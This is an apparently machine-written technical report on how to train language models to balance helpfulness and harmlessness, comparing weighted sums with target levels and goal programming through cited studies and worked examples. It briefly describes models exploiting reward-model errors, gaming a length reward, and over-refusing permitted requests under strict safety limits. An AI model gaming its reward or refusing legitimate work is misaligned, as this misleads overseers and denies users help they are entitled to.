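# Target levels or maximization: how to tell an AI model to balance several values

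## Two ways to tell a model how to balance its values

A large language model that works as an assistant should be helpful, harmless and truthful. Developers train for these values after the model has learned to predict text, but training that improves one value can damage another. They therefore have to decide how much of one value the model may give up for another. One way is to give each value a weight and train the model to maximize the weighted total. The other is to set a target level for each value that counts as good enough and train the model to reach it.

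Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, measured the conflict in agents, which are models that act through software tools instead of only answering. In one task, a user asks to increase a named patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't give the new dose. The model Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and wrote it into the patient's record, which scored 3 out of 3 for helpfulness and 1 out of 3 for safety, Plaut's word for harmlessness. After safety training, the same model asked for the dose before changing anything, and scored 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety.

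Plaut then took four models through safety training and trained them again, this time for helpfulness alone. Helpfulness rose and safety fell modestly, with the models keeping 84% of their safety gain relative to models trained only for helpfulness. Across all the training runs, the changes in the two scores lay near one descending line (R² = 0.77, so the line accounts for about three quarters of the variation). Training on both values at once gave another point on the same line. It is possible to do better on both values. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 2.60 on helpfulness and 2.51 on safety in the same tasks, and an agent that looks up the missing facts before acting typically earns full marks on both. Plaut's four models are small and the experiments cover a single training method, so the steepness of the line may not carry over to larger systems, but someone still has to choose a point on the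 line whenever training moves models along one.

### From a value to a number

Weights and levels both need numbers to work on. A value measure is a number that stands for how well a model's output does on one value. Plaut's grades are an example; a second language model gave them. More often the number comes from a reward model, which is a model trained on human judgments to score responses. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, set out the usual recipe. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and training adjusts the reward model until the preferred response gets the higher score. The formula behind this, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the two scores r₁ and r₂ into a probability:

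P(response 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If one response scores 2 points higher than another, there is an 88% chance that a person prefers it. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. That is fine for maximizing a score but a problem for setting a target level, because a score learned from comparisons alone has no zero point and no mark that means "acceptable". Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, describe a remedy for harmfulness in which people also label each response as safe or unsafe, and the training places the zero of the harm score at the border between the two.

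It also matters whether each value is measured separately. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 small reward models on judgments of helpfulness, judgments of harmlessness, or both together. In one of their examples, a request for an email raises a privacy problem. The harmlessness model scored a refusal higher than an informative reply, while the helpfulness model and the mixed model did the opposite. On test questions that at least one single-purpose model got right, the mixed model was right only 57% of the time for helpfulness and 62% for harmlessness. A mixed score also has a drawback for anyone writing instructions, because the exchange rate between the values is implicit in the training data and never stated.

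Once the measures exist, developers commonly use them in fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* describes the loop: the model writes responses to prompts, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. A model that maximizes a learned score without restraint may exploit the errors of the reward model, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, so the usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model, the model as it stood before this step:

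maximize the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(trained model ‖ base model)

Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x. The KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's own responses, of the logarithm of how many times as likely training has made each one. A response that becomes 20 times as likely contributes ln 20, or about 3, so with β = 0.1 it needs 0.3 extra points of reward to offset the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), another textbook, reports that most implementations as of 2026 use a KL distance of this kind, although *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent models do without it. The penalty also affects which combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness the model can reach, since a large β keeps the model close to where it began.

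### Four candidate models

Suppose several training runs have produced four candidate models, with the scores below on two value measures that each run from 0 to 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every response has the same scores as the model that produced it.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum (0.7 and 0.3) | At least 45 on both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 69 | no |
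| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | yes |
| C | 20 | 90 | 41 | no |
| D | 46 | 46 | 46 | yes |

B beats D on both values, so D can be rejected without instructions about how much helpfulness is worth. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) uses the standard definition of dominance, in which one model dominates another if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. A model is Pareto-efficient if no other model dominates it. A, B and C are all Pareto-efficient, because moving from any of them to another gains on one value and loses on the other. They make up the Pareto front of this set, and choosing among them takes a judgment about values.

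A weighted sum (also called linear scalarization) expresses that judgment as one score:

score = w₁ · helpfulness + w₂ · harmlessness

With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, one point of helpfulness is worth 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, points of harmlessness anywhere on the scale. A wins with 69 because its helpfulness of 90 more than makes up for its harmlessness of 20.

A target, or aspiration level, of at least 45 on each value rejects A and C, however well they do on their stronger value. B and D both meet it, and the target alone does not rank B above D, although B is clearly better. Accepting the first option that meets the targets is called satisficing, and whether to do so is a separate decision.

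Changing the weights changes the model's replies. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) prints replies to a request for a sexually explicit scene between two adults. With a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness and 0.2 on helpfulness, the model refused in one sentence. With equal weights, it still refused but offered to write a romantic scene instead. On a harmless request for personal advice, both settings gave useful answers that differed mainly in tone. These are single examples, but they fit the idea that the weights matter most on prompts where the values conflict.

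A method can also combine weights and targets. *Safe RLHF* (2023) scores helpfulness and harm separately, sets a limit on harm, and maximizes helpfulness within that limit. With a minimum harmlessness score of 45, this method selects B from the four candidates.

### On average, or every time

A target is incomplete without a defined scope. "Harmlessness of at least 45" may refer to the average over many responses or to each response separately, and a model can meet the target on average while some of its responses fall below 45.

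An assistant that tosses a coin at every prompt and lets A answer on heads and C on tails has an average helpfulness of (90 + 20)/2 = 55 and an average harmlessness of (20 + 90)/2 = 55. Both averages are ten points above the floor of 45, but no response reaches 45 on both values, because heads gives (90, 20) and tails gives (20, 90). B has lower averages but always meets the floor on both values. If only averages count and such mixtures are allowed, the coin toss dominates B, so B's place on the Pareto front also depends on whether the values are measured per response or on average.

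The difference is whether scoring comes before or after averaging. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) calls the approach scalarized expected returns if averaging comes first and expected scalarized returns if scoring comes first. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) points out that the order doesn't matter for a weighted sum. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the coin toss gets 55 either way: 0.7 · 55 + 0.3 · 55 from the averages, or (69 + 41)/2 from the separate draws. But the order does matter if a pass scores 1 and a miss scores 0, because the averages (55, 55) earn 1 while each separate draw earns 0. So setting targets requires choosing an order. A weighted sum avoids that choice only because it always lets a good response make up for a bad one.

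Peng and colleagues call this effect "safety compensation" when it happens with harm scores. In their smallest example, a model gives two responses with harm scores of −10 and +5, where anything above zero is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model passes even though one response is unsafe. They also took a model whose average was already below the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe, and trained it further. Training under the average limit did not make it safer, but training that counted only the positive part of each harm score reduced the number of unsafe responses. In the two-response example, that rule replaces −10 with 0, which raises the average to +2.5, so the model fails.

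*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) shows how many unacceptable responses a limit on average loss can allow when safety losses cannot be negative. Suppose the average loss must be at most 0.1 and any loss above 1 is unacceptable. A model with a loss of 1.5 on 5% of prompts and zero on the rest passes, because its average loss is 0.075. The share of unacceptable responses must still be below 10%, since losses above 1 on 10% or more of prompts would push the average over 0.1. Peng and colleagues' harm scores have no such limit, because a very safe response can offset a very unsafe one.

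The main reason to set targets on the average is that it is hard to train a model to meet a limit on every response. *Safe RLHF* starts with a limit on every response but replaces it with a limit on the average, because guaranteeing safety for all possible responses is difficult. Taken literally, a limit on every response may be impossible to meet, because a language model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every string of words some probability, including the harmful ones.

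Some methods fall between the two. Entesari and Fazlyab have the developer set a threshold and the share of safety examples that may exceed it, which is at most 5% in their main experiments. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, object that limiting the share of exceptions doesn't account for how bad they are. They set a limit for each prompt, so the probability of refusing must be above a minimum on each unsafe prompt and below a maximum on each safe one. If a limit is too strict for a particular prompt, training can loosen it, with a penalty that grows with the size of the exception.

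Whether a model should balance its values in each response or on average across many depends on who bears the result. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a treatment that trades a cure against side effects, where each patient cares about their own outcome, not the average. Harm from a response also matters to the individual it affects, so it should be judged response by response, while the running cost of long answers can be averaged. Agents that take many steps can also balance values at each step, which *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) treats as a third setting with its own trade-offs.

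### Where the two approaches come from

Targets have been used longest in operations research, the mathematical study of planning, and in decision analysis, which helps people choose between options that differ in several respects. Entesari and Fazlyab's tolerated share, for instance, derives from work that Abraham Charnes and William Cooper published in 1959. They also developed goal programming, a method for getting as close as possible to several targets at once. Decision analysts use weights too, so the two approaches do not divide neatly by discipline.

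Reinforcement learning developed around a single reward that a system collects step by step and tries to maximize, and a weighted sum combines several values into one such reward. Nonlinear scoring rules, such as one that gives no extra credit beyond a target, fit less easily. The *Practical Guide* explains that under these rules the score of a whole run no longer equals the score of the present step plus the score of what follows, and many standard algorithms rely on that equality.

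This helps explain why language models are commonly aligned with a weighted sum. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, call it the "dominant practical workaround". OpenAI writes that the set of reward signals and their "relative weighting" shape the behaviour that training produces. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) cites Kimi k1.5, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, whose developers added a length reward to the main reward with an explicit weight. Plaut also used a weighted sum when training on both values, preferring the run with the higher plain average of the two scores.

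Common use is weak evidence that a method is better, and specialists disagree about which to prefer. Liang and colleagues complain that weights depend on the scale of each reward and need retuning for every task, but they find that methods with limits are often unstable and hard to optimize. Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, recommends hard limits for safety but warns that they can make a model refuse too much. The two methods also overlap, because training toward a target usually works by finding a weight that produces the target level.

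Someone writing the instructions has to make several decisions, roughly in this order. The first is whether weights can express the intended balance. If they can't, the writer has to decide which targets to set, how to count a shortfall, and whether the model should stop once it meets the targets. The numbers then have to come from people, who may find questions about weights easier to answer than questions about targets, or the reverse, and a model has to be trained to reflect those numbers. Because every value measure is imperfect, the writer also has to decide whether each target is a floor, a ceiling or an exact level. Some sets of targets will be impossible to meet together, so the writer needs a rule for which targets to relax. Seeing which trade-offs are achievable may be a reason to revise the targets before fixing them. The last question is how the people who set the targets, and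 the models trained on them, might game them.

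## Setting weights and maximizing their sum

The ratio of two weights in a weighted sum is an exchange rate between units of two measures. It sets how much gain on one objective makes up for a loss on another, which *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) calls a value trade-off. The ratio means nothing until the units are specified. *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the weights as the "relative importance" of each objective, which leads to mistakes because it leaves out the units.

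Suppose a developer cares most about harmlessness and gives it a weight of 0.7, leaving 0.3 for helpfulness. Among the candidate models of the running example, A (helpfulness 90, harmlessness 20) scores 41, B (50, 50) scores 50 and C (20, 90) scores 69, so C wins. If a colleague then reports harmlessness on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100 and nobody changes the weights, A scores 27.14, B 15.35 and C 6.63. A now wins, although it is the least harmless of the three. Before the change, one point of helpfulness could make up for 0.43 points of harmlessness (0.3/0.7). Now it makes up for 0.43 units of the new scale, or 43 of the old points, which is a hundred times as much. With the helpfulness weight still at 0.3, the harmlessness weight would have to be 70 to restore the original trade-off.

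The same confusion can arise when both scales run from 0 to 100. If the candidates' harmlessness scores lie between 88 and 92 and their helpfulness scores between 20 and 90, then with the weights above, harmlessness can change a comparison by at most 2.8 points and helpfulness by up to 21. The weights are right if the developer meant them as an exchange rate between points on the two scales, but wrong if the 0.7 was meant to express that harmlessness matters most. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, therefore recommends "swing weighting", which takes into account how far apart the best and worst options are on each criterion.

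*Preference Orchestrator* shows how easily a score can be mistaken for a weight. The method trains a small network to pick weights for each prompt, using training data from responses that people preferred. If such a response scores 2 on harmlessness and 0 on helpfulness, a softmax with its temperature set to 1 turns those scores into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The method did better than existing ones in the experiments, so the numbers are useful. But they measure how much of each value a good response had, which doesn't determine how much of that value people would give up for something else.

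### What normalization cures

The standard remedy for mismatched units is to normalize each measure by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If harmlessness has a standard deviation of 20 on the long scale and therefore 0.2 on the short one, a response 10 points better than the mean on the long scale gets a normalized score of +0.5 on both.

Developers often normalize rewards as part of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage, which determines how much more or less likely training makes that response. With several rewards, the simplest procedure is to add them up first and normalize the total. *Decomposer* (2026) explains that a reward that varies widely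 can still dominate this total, regardless of the intended weighting.

In an extreme case, the weight has no effect. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agents trained with an extra reward at every step. Training collapsed with three different coefficients on that reward, spanning a tenfold range. When one reward supplies nearly all the variation in the total, its coefficient scales both the differences between responses and the standard deviation they are divided by, so it cancels.

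Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalize each reward separately before taking the weighted sum. Units no longer matter, but the exchange rate between rewards now depends on the model. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that a weight w on a normalized reward acts as w/σ on the raw reward, where σ is the reward's standard deviation. If training makes the model more uniformly harmless and σ falls from 20 to 5, each point of harmlessness counts four times as much as before, though nobody chose that increase. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also points out that when the reward model is noisy, dividing by a small σ magnifies differences that are mostly error.

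Rewards that rise and fall together cause further trouble. Olaleye and colleagues give the covariance between the weighted sum and each normalized reward k, where ρ is the correlation between two rewards:

covariance with reward k = wₖ + the sum of wⱼ · ρⱼₖ over the other rewards j

If two rewards, each with variance 1, have weights of 1.0 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.6, their weighted sum has a covariance of 1.0 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 1.3 with the first and 0.5 + 1.0 · 0.6 = 1.1 with the second, so the two-to-one preference nearly disappears. Olaleye and colleagues tried to undo this by decorrelating the rewards before applying the weights. With three or four rewards, the training reward rose by almost 4%, but accuracy on new tasks did not improve. In a mathematics task with two nearly identical rewards, the transformation gave the lower-weighted one, for correct formatting, a negative weight,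 and that reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Olaleye and colleagues also note that a developer who wants the weights to apply to the raw rewards has no reason to correct for correlation.

Normalization doesn't correct for one value being easier to learn than another. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, to solve mathematics problems correctly in at most 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by no more than 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the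 length weight also had steadier effects under this condition. The condition acts as a small target inside the weighted sum, because correctness has to reach a threshold before length counts.

### Balanced options that no weight selects

Even with well-chosen units, some reasonable compromises never get the highest score, whatever the weights. Let w be the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on harmlessness, with both measured on the 0–100 scale. A scores 90w + 20(1 − w) = 20 + 70w, C scores 20w + 90(1 − w) = 90 − 70w, and B always scores 50.

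| Weight on helpfulness | A | B | C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 41 | 50 | 69 | C |
| 0.45 | 51.5 | 50 | 58.5 | C |
| 0.50 | 55 | 50 | 55 | A or C |
| 0.55 | 58.5 | 50 | 51.5 | A |
| 0.70 | 69 | 50 | 41 | A |

A beats B whenever w is above 3/7 (about 0.43), and C beats B whenever w is below 4/7 (about 0.57). Every weight meets at least one of these conditions, so B never wins. As w passes 0.5, the choice switches from C to A and helpfulness jumps from 20 to 90. A developer who finds C not helpful enough and raises w a little at a time will see no change until that point, and then get a model that is far less harmless.

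B is an unsupported point, meaning a Pareto-efficient outcome that no weighted sum selects. On a graph with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical axis, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line with slope −w/(1 − w). Maximizing the sum means sliding this line outward until it touches the last candidate. The line through A and C passes through (55, 55), and B lies inside it at (50, 50), so whatever its slope, the sliding line reaches A or C after it has passed B. *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) argues geometrically that varying the weights can reach every part of the Pareto front only if the front has no dents like the one at B.

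Even if B improved to (56, 56), which is above the line, it would have the highest weighted sum only for weights between about 0.486 and 0.514. A developer who tried eleven evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1 would find it only at 0.5. *Adaptive weighted-sum method for bi-objective optimization* reports that the solutions found with a series of weights are often badly spread along the front.

Other formulas can select B. The Tchebycheff method measures how far each option falls short of an ideal on each value and counts only the largest gap. With an ideal of 90 on both values and equal weights, the largest gap is 70 for A and C and 40 for B, so B wins. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (Frommann, 2026) compares weighted sums with three other kinds of formula and lists access to unsupported regions among the things that depend on the choice. The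 meaning of a weight also depends on the formula. In the Tchebycheff method, a weight scales a gap and no longer sets the rate at which gains on one value offset losses on another.

Choosing between A and C at random, like the coin toss described earlier, fills the gap only on average. An assistant that uses A for a share p of prompts and C for the rest has an average helpfulness of 20 + 70p and an average harmlessness of 90 − 70p, so varying p gives every point on the line between the two models. Maximizing the weighted sum doesn't determine p either. At w = 0.5 the sum is 55 for every value of p, and at any other weight the best p is 0 or 1. To get an even split, someone has to set p directly or require an average helpfulness of, for example, at least 55. Language models already choose their words partly at random, so gaps in their averages may be rarer than in a list of four candidates.

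### When the sum rises and one value falls

The running example only involves choosing between finished models. Training changes a model step by step to increase the weighted sum, and a value can decline along the way even though its weight is positive. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) calls this cross-objective interference. It counts a value as affected if the value falls from its peak by more than the usual noise and by more than 15% of its range, while another value improves.

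Lu and Jiang compared nine algorithms. The simplest is a weighted sum with equal weights. Another adjusts the weights during training, and a third is a smoothed version of the Tchebycheff method. The Lagrangian method is meant to keep chosen values above a floor, and PAMA, by He and Maghsudi, combines the rewards by its own rule. The other four (MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO) balance the separate updates for each value. Lu and Jiang trained four models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and five with 7 to 8 billion, from the Qwen, SmolLM, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral families, but used only one or two of the algorithms on the larger models.

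The main experiment uses MATH-500, a set of math problems, and three yes-or-no rewards: whether the final answer is right (accuracy), whether the response shows its steps (clarity), and whether it is shorter than the average training response so far (conciseness). With equal weights, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base peaked at about 50% and ended at 36%, while clarity rose to 99% and the average response shrank from 989 tokens to 113. When Lu and Jiang trained the same model on accuracy alone, its accuracy fell less than half as far from its peak and ended at 53.5%, with responses of about 505 tokens. So most of the decline in the first run came from training on the three values together.

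Changing the algorithm did not remove the problem. On this model and its instruction-tuned version, every algorithm except PAMA lost at least 10 percentage points of accuracy from its peak, and MGDA lost up to 42. The Lagrangian and Tchebycheff methods also had losses this large, so the failure is not limited to fixed weights. These two methods ended with higher accuracy (about 44%) on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base than the plain weighted sum, but their responses were much longer.

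PAMA avoided the decline only because it failed to learn the task. He and Maghsudi proved that it converges to a point where no small change improves every objective at once, but the proof gives little information about which balance the model will reach. In their tests on GPT-2, a small older model, PAMA beat a fixed weighted sum. Its rule sets negative advantages to zero, then updates the model by the smallest advantage among the objectives. A correct answer that is longer than average therefore produces no update, which may explain the failure on MATH-500.

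The choice of model made more difference than the choice of algorithm. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the plain weighted sum was the only method that made the objectives interfere with one another. PAMA again failed to learn, and all the other methods improved accuracy, clarity and conciseness together. Larger models also differed under the same method of adjusting the weights, with accuracy falling from 67% to 51% on Qwen2.5-7B-Base and rising from 31% to 80% on Qwen3-8B-Base.

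The conciseness reward probably makes these results look worse than a more sensible measure would. It compares each response's length with a running average, which falls as responses get shorter, so the model can keep getting the reward by shortening further. On XSum, a summarization task, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. A fixed length limit, like the one in the GDPO experiments, gives no extra reward for shortening a response that is already within the limit.

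### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang explain interference by looking at one small training step. Let p(y) be the present probability of response y, and s(y) its weighted score. The step picks the new probabilities that maximize the average score minus a penalty of KL/η, where KL is the divergence from the present model and η is the step size. The solution multiplies each old probability by an exponential of the score and rescales, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

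p_new(y) ∝ p(y) · e^(η·s(y))

For small η, e^(η·s) is close to 1 + η·s, which gives

p_new(y) ≈ p(y) · [1 + η · (s(y) − average s)]

A response with an above-average score becomes more likely in proportion to its lead. To find out what happens to one value r, such as accuracy, multiply each change in probability by r(y) and add up over all responses. The result is the covariance of r and s:

change in average r ≈ η · Cov(r, s)

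So accuracy rises if the responses with high total scores also tend to be the accurate ones, and falls if they tend to be the inaccurate ones. For a weighted sum of accuracy a and conciseness c, the covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(a, s) = w_a · Var(a) + w_c · Cov(a, c)

Suppose accuracy has a variance of 0.04, conciseness has a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is −0.05, as it would be if half the responses counted as concise and those scored 0.2 lower on accuracy on average. With both weights at 1, accuracy's covariance with the weighted sum is 0.04 − 0.05 = −0.01, so accuracy falls even though it has the same weight as conciseness. The covariance for conciseness is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20, so conciseness rises quickly. With a weight of 2 on accuracy and 1 on conciseness, the covariances are 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03 for accuracy and 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15 for conciseness. Both values improve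 as long as the accuracy weight is between 1.25 and 5 times the conciseness weight.

Conciseness dominates at equal weights because it varies more, so normalizing each reward also fixes this example. Accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.2 and conciseness has one of 0.5, so equal weights on the normalized rewards are equivalent to weights of 5 and 2 on the raw ones, a ratio of 2.5. Lu and Jiang did not include GDPO among the nine algorithms, so their results don't show how much it would have helped. GDPO cannot help in every case. For example, if the weights were 0.3 for accuracy and 1.0 for conciseness, with the same correlation of −0.5, the formula of Olaleye and colleagues would give 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and accuracy would fall again.

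The evidence for the law is mixed. On IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, the covariance for helpfulness was negative on 42% of prompts, far more often than for the other values, and helpfulness ended slightly below its starting level. But on MATH-500 the covariance was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts, and accuracy still dropped from 50% to 36%. The law describes one small step on the training prompts, and whole training runs can turn out differently. Lu and Jiang add a separate analysis of convergence to explain why some models get worse and others do not. In this analysis, training can stall at solutions that favour the easy values if the model initially gives the best response too little probability. They say that checking the analysis's assumptions on modern language models would take too much computation.

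### A controller that raises neglected weights

Lu and Jiang's controller, COVER, uses the covariance law to adjust weights during training. It tracks the covariance between each value's reward and how strongly training promotes or suppresses each response. If a running average of this covariance falls below a set level, COVER raises that value's weight, and a larger shortfall brings a larger increase. It never lowers a weight. When every average is at or above its set level, training with COVER works like training on a plain weighted sum.

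On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, COVER's best setting raised final accuracy from 35.8% to 43.5%, leaving it 10.1 points below its peak instead of 14.9. But the share of responses that counted as concise fell from 96% to 86%. On MBPP, a programming test, COVER reduced the drop in the pass rate from 14.1 to 9.0 points, but responses were again less concise. The clearest result was with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where accuracy fell 20 points from its peak with the plain weighted sum and 4 points with COVER, which ended at 65%.

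These gains depend on the setting. When the required levels were within the covariance's normal range on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, COVER did no better than equal weights. The covariance never reached the levels that worked, so the controller raised the accuracy weight at every step, reaching 74% of the total at the best setting. This is close to deciding in advance to keep raising the accuracy weight. A test on IFEval suggests that the timing of the weight changes also has some effect. COVER met 71% of the instructions, compared with 68% when its average weights were held fixed, although it did slightly worse on helpfulness. COVER could not stop the collapse on XSum, where the summaries lost nearly half their coverage within ten steps. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, only the mildest setting both reliably reduced the drop in accuracy and ended above equal weights.

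### The case for weights

A weighted sum gives a training algorithm one number to raise and ranks any set of models, including a set in which none is good on every value. If all the weights are positive, the model with the highest sum is Pareto-efficient, because any model that dominated it would have a higher sum. With targets alone, a set of floors may reject every candidate or accept a model that is worse than another on every value, as the floor of 45 did with D.

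The sum also rises with every improvement and has no arbitrary cutoff. Suppose one model scores 90 on helpfulness and 44.9 on harmlessness, and another scores 45 on both. A floor of 45 rejects the first and accepts the second because of a tenth of a point, which a reward model probably can't measure reliably. With equal weights, the two score 67.45 and 45, and that tenth of a point matters as much as any other. Because the exchange rate between the values is the same everywhere, a developer who has thought about it once can predict how the rule will settle cases nobody considered.

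Results on IFEval provide some evidence that this simple method works well in practice. Lu and Jiang scored responses on instruction following, conciseness and helpfulness, which they measured by length up to 150 words. Of the nine algorithms, only the plain weighted sum and the one that adjusts its weights kept all three scores above 0.69. The Tchebycheff method ended up producing one-token responses. The Lagrangian method followed instructions best, but its conciseness score was 0.58, below its floor of 0.85. Changing the fixed weights also had the expected effect. Raising the helpfulness weight from 0.33 to 0.45 increased helpfulness from 0.72 to 0.95 and lowered instruction following from 0.69 to 0.63.

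A constant exchange rate is still a strong assumption. Under equal weights, a rise in harmlessness from 20 to 30 counts the same as a rise from 80 to 90, and A beats B because its 40 extra points of helpfulness outweigh its 30 fewer points of harmlessness, even though A scores only 20 on harmlessness. If the developer raises the harmlessness weight enough for B to beat A, C has the highest score. A developer who wants B needs a rule that makes a point worth more when a value is low than when it is high.

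## Setting targets and measuring the shortfall

A target can supply such a rule. If each value has a target of 70, only points up to 70 count. A's helpfulness of 90 is then worth no more than 70, so it no longer makes up for a harmlessness of 20. Goal programming applies this idea by measuring how far each option falls short of the targets and choosing the one with the smallest shortfall.

Goal programming began with *Optimal Estimation of Executive Compensation by Linear Programming*, in which Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson (1955) looked for a formula for executive pay in a division of General Electric. The formula had to satisfy conditions fixed in advance, such as the signs of some coefficients. González-Pachón and Romero (2010) explain in *Goal Programming* that ordinary regression couldn't handle these conditions. Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson instead minimized the sum of the absolute gaps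 between the formula and the data. They split each gap into a part above and a part below so that linear programming could solve the problem. Charnes and Cooper introduced the name "goal programming" in 1961, in an appendix to their textbook, where they used the method to find a compromise among requirements that no plan could satisfy together.

### Shortfall and excess

For each value i, goal programming starts from one equation:

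fᵢ(x) + nᵢ − pᵢ = gᵢ

Here fᵢ(x) is option x's score on value i, gᵢ is the target for that value, nᵢ is the shortfall and pᵢ is the excess. Neither nᵢ nor pᵢ can be negative, and at most one is above zero. If the target for helpfulness is 70, option A's score of 90 gives it an excess of 20, and option B's score of 50 gives it a shortfall of 20.

The developer then decides which deviations are unwanted. In *Goal Programming Variants*, Jones and Tamiz (2010) give three business examples. A shortfall is unwanted for profit, an excess for cost, and both for workforce size. In this report's terms, profit has a floor, cost has a ceiling and workforce size has an exact target.

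This decision can change the result, as the example from the 1961 appendix shows. A plan consists of two nonnegative quantities, x₁ and x₂, which must satisfy 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 12 and 5x₁ ≤ 10. The goals are x₁ + x₂ ≥ 8 and x₂ − x₁ ≥ 4, but within these limits x₁ + x₂ never exceeds 6. If only shortfalls count, the best plan is x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 6, which misses the first goal by 2 and exceeds the second by 2. If an excess counts as well, the best plan is x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 4.8, which misses the first goal by 2.4 and meets the second exactly.

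Jones and Tamiz distinguish goals from hard constraints. An option that breaks a hard constraint is rejected, while one that misses a goal is penalized but stays in the comparison. The test of "at least 45 on both" in the first table used the targets as hard constraints. A test of "at least 70 on both" would have rejected all four models, but if the same targets were goals, the models could still be ranked.

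### Three ways to combine the shortfalls

With floors of 70 on both values, the four models have these shortfalls:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Shortfalls | Total | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 0 and 50 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 20 and 20 | 40 | 20 |
| C | 20 | 90 | 50 and 0 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 46 | 46 | 24 and 24 | 48 | 24 |

Weighted goal programming adds the shortfalls:

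minimize w₁ · n₁/k₁ + w₂ · n₂/k₂

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each shortfall matters, and k₁ and k₂ convert different units to a common scale. Both measures here run from 0 to 100, so k₁ and k₂ can be 1. With equal weights, B has the lowest penalty, even though it is an unsupported point. More generally, if w is the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on harmlessness, A's penalty is 50(1 − w), B's is 20 and C's is 50w, so B's is the lowest for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

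B wins because the method ignores A's excess of 20 points. If the developer subtracted each excess from the total, A's penalty would fall to 30 and the ranking would again be that of a weighted sum. The ranking is also that of a weighted sum when the targets are so high that no model exceeds them. With targets of 95, the totals are 80 for A and C, 90 for B and 98 for D, so A and C tie for first place. B loses its lead once the common target passes 80. A developer who wants a balanced model and sets very high targets to be safe therefore gets an unbalanced one with this method.

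Lexicographic goal programming puts the goals in strict order of priority:

lexicographically minimize (h₁, h₂, …)

Each h is the penalty at one priority level. The method first minimizes h₁, then uses h₂ to choose among the options that tie on h₁, and so on. C wins if harmlessness comes first, because it alone reaches 70, and A wins if helpfulness comes first. Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *Goal Programming and Multiple Objective Optimizations*, express the order with coefficients chosen so that no multiple of a lower one is as large as a higher one. With harmlessness first, a model scoring 70 on harmlessness and 5 on helpfulness would therefore beat one scoring 69 and 95.

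Jones and Tamiz cite Romero's argument that this strict ordering suits people who have an order in mind and don't want to trade one goal against another, such as lives against money. The target makes the ordering less severe than it sounds, because the first value stops counting once it reaches its target. If the harmlessness target is 50 instead of 70, B and C both meet it. The choice then depends on helpfulness, and B wins with a shortfall of 20 against C's 50. A developer who puts harmlessness first therefore has to set its target carefully, since that number determines how much the other values affect the choice.

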